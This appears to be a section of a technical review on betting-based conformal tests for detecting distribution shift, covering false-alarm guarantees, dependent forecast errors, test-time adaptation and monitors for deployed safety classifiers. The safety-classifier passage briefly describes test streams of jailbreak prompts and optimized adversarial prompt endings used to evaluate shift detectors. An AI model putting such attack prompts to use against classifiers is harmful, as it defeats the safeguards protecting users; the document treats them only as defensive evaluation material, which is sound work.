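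In simulations with 1,000 calibration scores and a shift to N(1,1), the conditional CTM's median delay was 24 observations when the shift came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 ordinary observations. After the same wait, the restarting portfolio detected 90% of shifts within 72 observations, while the conditional CTM needed 245. On ImageNet-C, with 1,000 calibration images and 8,000 clean images before the corrupted ones, the median delay was 51 images for the restarting portfolio and 245 for the conditional CTM. Within 100 corrupted images, the restarting portfolio had detected 82% of the shifts, and neither CTM had detected any. The CTMs were faster only when the shift came after 125 clean images, because they place no bets during an initial warm-up and so had not lost any money.

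The restarting portfolio uses the same taxed bets, so it needs a large calibration set and cannot detect changes that leave the mean of v at 0.5. It also has to track every portfolio it has started, and the memory required grows with the square of the number of observations. This would be a serious obstacle for a service that handles millions of requests.

### What the guarantees promise

The predictive rank martingale keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below α on average over calibration sets. This probability may be higher for an individual hospital's calibration set, but if the average is 5%, at most one set in ten can have a probability of 50% or more. For the conditional CTM and the restarting portfolio, the probability is at most α for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets, with no guarantee for the rest.

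Kuang and Xia point out that the second promise does not imply the first. If the unlucky sets always led to a false alarm, the overall probability could be as high as

α + (1 − α)δ = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14.5%

with the values that Shaer and colleagues used in their simulations. Liu and colleagues give the same bound. It describes a worst case, and in Kuang and Xia's own simulations with Gaussian data the conditional CTM stayed below 5%. They did construct an example with continuous data that exceeds its target, with a false alarm probability of at least 1.22% instead of 1%, but it uses five calibration points and δ = 0.9, which nobody would choose in practice. A hospital that wants 5% overall can set δ to 0.025 and raise the alarm threshold from 20 to 39. With 1,000 calibration patients, this increases ε from 0.039 to 0.047, a modest cost.

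Their other counterexample matters more in practice. They calibrated on 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, scored 0 or 1, and then monitored 200 more tosses of the same coin. The conditional CTM raised a false alarm in all 5,000 runs, compared with 3.4% for the order bet. Ties caused the false alarms. About half of the calibration scores are at most 0 and all are at most 1, so v averages 0.75 although nothing has changed. The theory assumes continuous scores, so a hospital whose model rounds its predictions would first have to break ties at random.

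| Method | False alarm guarantee | Proved growth of the delay after t₀ ordinary observations | Changes in spread alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional CTM | For most calibration sets | None proved for late shifts | Missed |
| Restarting portfolio | For most calibration sets | At most like ln t₀ | No expected profit |
| Order and dispersion bets | On average over calibration sets | At most roughly like √t₀ | Detected |

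The bounds in the third column apply to shifts large enough for the method, and the last one also requires a large enough calibration set. Neither Kuang and Xia nor Liu and colleagues compared their methods with the other group's. Restarting could in principle be combined with the exact odds, since an average of fair games is fair.

### Limits on any method

Kuang and Xia prove that a test is useless if its false alarm probability must be at most α for every calibration set and every distribution. Their argument starts with any calibration set and any distribution Q for the new patients. It then constructs a population that follows Q except for a tiny proportion ε of patients who are exact copies of those in the calibration set. This population could have produced the calibration set, although that would be extremely unlikely, and new patients from it look almost exactly like patients from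 Q. There would then be no shift between the calibration set and the new patients, so the test could raise an alarm with probability at most α. Letting ε shrink to zero gives the same limit for Q itself. The test is therefore no more likely to detect a shift than to raise a false alarm. This result doesn't apply to the methods above because their false alarm probability can exceed α for some calibration sets, either for a stated share δ of them or as part of an average.

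A second limit applies to tests whose guarantee holds on average. Suppose the calibration data come from P and the stream from Q. However long the hospital watches, the stream can only tell it what Q is. It must still decide whether its n calibration patients could have come from Q too, and no further data on P will arrive. The probability of ever detecting the shift is therefore no higher than that of the best test of Q against P using n observations. For a move from N(0,1) to N(μ,1), this gives a ceiling of

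Φ(√n·|μ| − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)),

where Φ⁻¹(1 − α) is 1.645 for α = 0.05. With 20 calibration patients and a shift of half a standard deviation, the ceiling is Φ(2.236 − 1.645), or about 72%. More than a quarter of such shifts would go undetected forever, with any score and any way of betting. With 50 patients the ceiling is 97%. The result of Shaer and colleagues that their test eventually detects a shift with certainty does not contradict this, because it applies only when the shift exceeds the tax for the calibration set in hand.

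The third limit is on how quickly a test can detect a shift. Liu and colleagues prove that if a test's probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, its delay must grow at least logarithmically with the time of the shift, even if the tester knows both distributions. The observations from t to 2t form t/d windows of d observations each. The false alarm probabilities of these windows add up to at most α, so at least one window has a false alarm probability of at most αd/t. If a shift begins at the start of that window and the test is to detect it within d observations, those observations must make this unlikely alarm likely. Each shifted observation adds, on average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) between the two distributions to the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. So d·KL has to be of the order of ln(t/α), up to smaller terms.

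The restarting portfolio matches this rate. In the simulations, its delay grew by 2.2 to 3.8 observations whenever the shift time was multiplied by e (about 2.7). The worst-case delay of CUSUM, which allows occasional false alarms, need not grow with the shift time.

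## Monitoring AI systems whose data depend on what came before, from 2024

If each score depends on the ones just before it, a conformal test can reject exchangeability even when nothing in the world has changed. Many AI systems produce such scores. A forecasting model's errors tend to persist from one hour to the next, and consecutive prompts to a chatbot often belong to one conversation. Some systems also update themselves as they run, so their scores depend on earlier data.

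### Forecast windows that overlap

Suppose that every day a hospital forecasts its emergency admissions for the next two days. Each day has a 50% chance, independent of all other days, of being so unusual that every forecast for it is badly wrong. A forecast's score is the number of such days among the two it covers.

Monday's forecast covers Tuesday and Wednesday, and Tuesday's covers Wednesday and Thursday. If Monday's forecast scores 0, Wednesday was a good day, so Tuesday's forecast cannot score 2. The probability of a 0 on Monday and a 2 on Tuesday is therefore zero. Wednesday's forecast covers Thursday and Friday, so it shares no days with Monday's, and the probability of a 0 on Monday and a 2 on Wednesday is 1/16. Exchangeability requires every pair of scores to have the same joint distribution, so the null hypothesis is false from the first week, even though bad days never become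 more or less common.

In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this for windows of any length above one. Their forecasts run 96 steps ahead, with a new one at every step, so consecutive windows share 95 of their 96 values. If the errors at individual steps are IID and the score is the sum of their squares, scores k steps apart have a correlation of (96 − k)/96, or zero once k reaches 96. The correlation is 0.99 for neighbouring scores and 0.5 for scores 48 steps apart, whereas exchangeable scores would have the same correlation at every distance.

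In a CTM, the resulting runs of similar scores count as evidence against exchangeability. With the bet 0.5/√p, four p-values of 0.05 in a row multiply the bettor's wealth by 25, enough to pass the usual alarm threshold of 20. Four independent p-values would all be that small about once in 160,000 tries. But when windows overlap, one score in the top 5% makes the next few likely to be there too. The bettor loses money in ordinary stretches, but the test raises an alarm if her wealth reaches 20 even once.

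Such an alarm is weak evidence about whether prediction sets still work. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) describes even short-range dependence as a strong violation of exchangeability, yet notes that conformal prediction performs well on time series in practice. This is probably because a prediction set needs only a roughly correct cut-off, which a long calibration record can supply even if neighbouring scores are similar.

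### Bets that tell a model how to update itself

Test-time adaptation means updating a deployed model on the data it receives, often without labels. A common approach adjusts the model to lower the entropy of its predictions, since confident predictions are more often correct. If this is taken too far, the model gives every image the same label with complete confidence.

Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, instead try to keep the entropies distributed as they were on familiar images. They use a betting test to decide how far to correct the model. For each new image, let u be the share of familiar images whose entropy was no higher, so that u is near 1 when the model is unusually undecided. The bettor multiplies her wealth by

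1 + ε(u − 0.5),

where she learns ε, a number between −2 and 2, from earlier images. If she is betting well, this function approximates the density of u after the shift. Integrating it gives an estimate of the rank that the image has among the new images:

Q(u) = ½εu² + (1 − ε/2)u.

The method looks up the familiar entropy with rank Q(u) and moves the model's entropy a small step towards it. With ε = 1, an image at the 90th percentile has a target at the 85.5th percentile. When the data have not shifted, ε stays near zero, Q(u) is close to u, and the model hardly changes.

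Bar and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-C at the highest level of corruption. It raised the accuracy of a vision transformer from 51.7% without adaptation to 67.4%, compared with 64.1% for the best of four methods that minimize entropy. It raised the accuracy of a ResNet, an older kind of network, from 31.4% to 38.9%, only slightly more than the best of the four did, while another of them reduced accuracy to 25.5%. They warn that label shift could cause unnecessary updates, because entropies rise when a stream contains more images from classes that are difficult for the model, even if the images themselves look the same as before.

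As the model adapts, its entropies return to normal and the bettor's wealth grows more slowly, even though the images are as corrupted as before. The updated model also depends on the images it has already processed, so its entropies may not be independent even when no shift has occurred.

### False alarms in a model that monitors itself

Han and colleagues call a design self-monitored adaptation when it uses the same errors to update a model and to test whether those updates are safe. They studied it with three published forecasting models, TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, whose parameters stayed frozen. A small filter learned to correct the forecasts by fitting a slope and an intercept for each of the 96 forecast steps. The five public datasets covered weather, road traffic, electricity use and electricity transformers (two datasets), and each had between 12,922 and 52,117 test steps.

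The monitor was a CTM with an alarm threshold of 20. It compared each score with the previous 250 and reset its wealth to 1 after every alarm. All 135 runs without artificially corrupted labels raised at least one alarm. Because a CTM with a sliding comparison set and repeated resets has no proven limit on false alarms, Han and colleagues also replayed the scores through a standard CTM, which keeps all earlier scores and never resets. It raised an alarm in all 180 runs. If the scores were exchangeable, at most 9 runs would be expected to raise one.

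Real records may contain real shifts, so these figures alone do not establish that the alarms were false, but a simulation without any shift does. Each run had 20,000 steps, and the two conditions differed only in whether neighbouring windows overlapped or used fresh random errors. The filter had the correct values from the start in half of the experiments and had to learn them in the other half. The last two columns compare sequences of every 96th score, which do not overlap, with matched blocks of consecutive scores.

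| Filter | Windows | Runs with an alarm, out of 60 | Alarms with every 96th score | Alarms in matched blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct from the start | Independent | 2–3 | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Correct from the start | Overlapping | 58–59 | 0.9% | 73.5% |
| Learning | Independent | 1–2 | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Learning | Overlapping | 54–55 | 0.3% | 71.9% |

The ranges cover three sets of random numbers for breaking ties. Exchangeable scores would produce at most three alarms in 60 runs on average. Overlap alone therefore accounts for nearly all the false alarms, and keeping only every 96th score removes them. Han and colleagues prove that doing so makes the scores independent and restores the guarantee when the filter has the correct values, but they have no such proof for a filter that is still learning.

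On the real records, the same thinning lowered the share of alarms from 63% to 3% if the filter received the true values immediately, and from 67% to 4% if it received them 96 steps later. The thinned sequences still span a whole record, so a large, lasting shift should have remained detectable. Dependence is therefore the more likely cause of most of the alarms. When the monitor used only every 96th score during adaptation, it still raised alarms in 11 and 10 of 45 runs. Thinning also slows detection. With hourly data, it leaves one score every four days, so a shift that takes 20 scores to detect takes 80 days.

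Overlap was only one source of dependence. Scoring each of the 96 steps separately removes the overlap, but between 21 and 90 of 90 runs still raised an alarm, depending on the step. The frozen models' errors alone, without any filter, raised alarms in all 45 runs. Real forecast errors also persist for reasons other than overlap, such as the weekly cycle in electricity use.

A learning filter can also create a trend in its own scores. Each score is a squared error divided by the variance the filter expects, and the scores average 96 once the filter has estimated that variance correctly. In another simulation without drift, the filter was still learning the variance when monitoring began, and the average score rose from 90.2 to 96.1. This rise looked like a shift and triggered alarms in all 60 runs. Holding the variance fixed reduced this to between one and three runs, and waiting at least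 2,000 steps before monitoring reduced it to zero. But on the real records, fixing the variance did not prevent the alarms.

### What the alarms did to the forecasts

An alarm increased the filter's uncertainty about what it had learned, so that it would adapt faster. This made the forecasts much worse on the weather record, where a disturbance lasted only three steps. With two of the three forecasting models, the errors in the corrected forecasts became so large that Han and colleagues stopped the runs. With the third, the final error was between 2.57 and 3.06, compared with 0.36 for a filter without a monitor.

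When the filter received the true values immediately, 60 of 450 runs failed in this way. Removing only the step that quadrupled the filter's uncertainty reduced that number to one. In practice, however, the next 96 values can't all be known until 96 steps later. With that delay, two of 450 runs failed with the original response and three failed without the quadrupling, so the benefit of the change is unproven for realistic use.

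Adaptation can also hide lasting changes. Han and colleagues introduced a sustained change and applied a change detector to the errors of a frozen model and an adapting one. Within 960 steps, the detector raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs for the frozen model and in none for the adapting model. The filter had absorbed the change within one forecast window. A hospital that updates its model could therefore keep an unmodified copy running and monitor the copy's errors too. The detector's usual guarantee does not cover dependent errors, although the detector raised no alarm in 45 matching runs without the change.

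In these experiments, the filter's updates made forecasts worse than those of the frozen models in 29 of 30 comparisons under two realistic schedules for receiving the true values. Another published correction method improved the forecasts in all 12 comparisons outside the weather record, so the poor result may be specific to the filter.

### Safety classifiers and a simpler test

A safety classifier scores prompts to a language model by how likely they are to be harmful. Its operator seldom learns quickly whether a score was right, so the scores themselves are attractive to monitor. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) studied four classifiers: a fine-tuned DeBERTa, Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma.

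Each test stream consisted of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 others. Leong used five kinds of change: paraphrases of harmful prompts, mixtures of languages, long texts with harmful passages, real attempts to get around a model's safeguards ("jailbreaks"), and prompts with endings that an algorithm had optimized to make a classifier err. Many of the long texts lost their harmful passage because the software kept only the first 1,000 characters. Since the prompts after the change were mostly harmful, the streams test whether a monitor detects a change in the mix of prompts. Such a change need not mean that the classifier has become less accurate.

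The main monitor used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample and raised an alarm when the statistic exceeded a threshold that Leong had set from 50 streams of harmless prompts. In 694 of 800 tests, it raised an alarm only after the change and raised none on a matching harmless stream. The other 106 tests failed because it raised an alarm before the change or on the harmless stream. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the change.

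The alternative was a martingale with the bet 0.3·p^(−0.7), using two-sided p-values against a fixed reference of 500 scores. A new copy of the martingale starts at 1 with every prompt, and the latest 50 copies are active at any time. The alarm sounds when any active copy reaches 1,000. The smallest possible p-value, 2/501, multiplies a copy's value by about 14, so three in a row are enough to trigger the alarm. Any p-value above about 0.18 reduces the value.

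On harmless streams, the martingale raised false alarms at rates of 0% to 1%, with the same settings for all four classifiers. The KS test, whose threshold Leong had set separately for each classifier, had rates of 2% to 9.5%. But Leong drew the martingale's harmless streams from the same 500 scores that formed its reference sample, so the reference matched the stream's distribution exactly, which would not happen in practice. The table shows how often each test detected a gradual change in which the share of prompts from the new source rose to 15% or 20% over 50 prompts.

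| Classifier | 15%: martingale | 15%: KS | 20%: martingale | 20%: KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, recorded scores | 60% | 33–57% | 93% | 67–87% |
| DeBERTa, simulated scores | 40% | 83% | 80% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 73% | 13% | 97% |
| ShieldGemma | 7% | 67% | 30% | 100% |

The ranges in the first row reflect three ways of setting the KS threshold. Leong claims only that the martingale doesn't need a separately tuned threshold for each classifier, not that it detects changes better. In an earlier version of the study, a different betting test had seemed better than KS at detecting weak changes, but Leong withdrew that result. The betting test had used 500 reference scores and KS only 100. With 500, KS detected the change in all 10 streams instead of 4, and sooner than the betting test.

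Leong also states that the martingale's false alarm guarantee is unproven, because the p-values all share one reference set. Even if that problem were solved, the threshold of 1,000 would keep the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5% only for up to 50 bettors. Each bettor has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, and a new one starts with every prompt, so the upper bound reaches 50% with 500 bettors.

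Ordinary variety in harmless traffic also caused false alarms. When Leong mixed general prompts with code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations, the KS test's false alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a representative sample of this traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. For traffic in which neighbouring prompts are strongly related, Leong recommends sampling at the boundaries between sessions, but adds that this alone does not make the data exchangeable.

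### Testing predictions given the past

When a hospital expects dependence, it can include the dependence in the null hypothesis. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents whose designers have a model of the environment. For each possible history, the model gives a set of distributions for the next observation. The null hypothesis is that the true distribution always lies in this set. That distribution may change from step to step and depend on the whole past, so the method does not assume exchangeability or a stable distribution.

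In one of their examples, an agent moves along a line of cells. The model says that a move to the right succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%, and otherwise the agent slips to the left. A bettor receives 1.1 times her stake if the move succeeds and 0.4 times if it fails. The most favourable distribution that the model allows gives her an average return of

0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995,

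so she cannot expect to gain while the model is right. If wind then raises the probability of success to 95%, her average return becomes 1.065, and her wealth typically reaches 20 after about 67 moves to the right. Ville's inequality still limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 5%.

The same idea works for the earlier example, in which each patient's score matches the previous one with probability 0.9. These scores satisfy a null hypothesis that allows any matching probability between 0.85 and 0.95, so a bettor could profit only if the probability moved outside that range.

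Kurečka and colleagues prove that for any monitor with a valid false alarm guarantee, some betting monitor never raises its alarm later. This holds when there are finitely many possible observations and each set of distributions is a convex polytope, such as one given by upper and lower limits on the probabilities. The monitor they recommend averages many bets that use chosen features of the past, such as the agent's position. In 925 tests across 23 environments, it detected mismatches sooner than existing monitors.

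The extra assumption, which a conformal test does not need, is that someone can write down such a model and that its sets contain the truth as long as nothing is wrong. If the sets are too narrow, the monitor will raise an alarm because the model was wrong from the start, and if they are too wide, it will miss real changes that stay inside them. A hospital that knows only that its patients' scores are somehow related has no null hypothesis of this kind to test.

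### What current software offers

MAPIE's *Exchangeability Testing* describes three uses of the library. A developer can test a stored dataset before calibrating a model, test a stream as labelled observations arrive, or monitor the model's risk with the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas. The first two often need labels too, but a representative batch of labels can arrive late. After a rejection, MAPIE recommends finding the source of the shift, retraining or recalibrating if appropriate, and testing again.

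For streams, MAPIE includes the Simple Jumper and a plug-in martingale. By default, they use a level of 0.05 and make no decision before 100 observations. MAPIE's *Exchangeability Tests* recommends using several tests together, but the library runs each test at the full level, so someone who runs both martingales should halve the level of each to keep the total at 0.05.

Hennhöfer and colleagues describe the package nonconform, which includes the Simple Jumper, bets of the form εp^(ε−1), mixtures of these, and a version that restarts to detect late changes. nonconform's *Exchangeability Martingales* warns that these tools do not correct for temporal dependence. It also advises users who keep a fixed calibration set to treat alarms as monitoring signals, unless they have separately justified the p-values. The code examples in the documentation and the paper use a fixed calibration set, so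 the stated limit on false alarms does not automatically apply to someone who copies them. The developers let users decide whether to retrain. Two other Python packages, *online-cp* and crepes, also include martingales for testing exchangeability.

### Evidence from live systems

None of these experiments used data from a live system. Han and colleagues replayed stored forecasts, Leong assembled streams from existing collections of prompts, and Bar and colleagues used standard image collections. MAPIE's *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier* uses computer-generated data, although its title refers to a deployed classifier. Prinster and colleagues tested *WATCH* on existing datasets with simulated shifts.

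Replays are useful because the experimenter can choose when a change happens and run many methods on the same data. They cannot measure how often a hospital's monitor would raise an alarm in a year of ordinary operation, how many of those alarms staff could trace to a real change, or whether acting on them would help patients.
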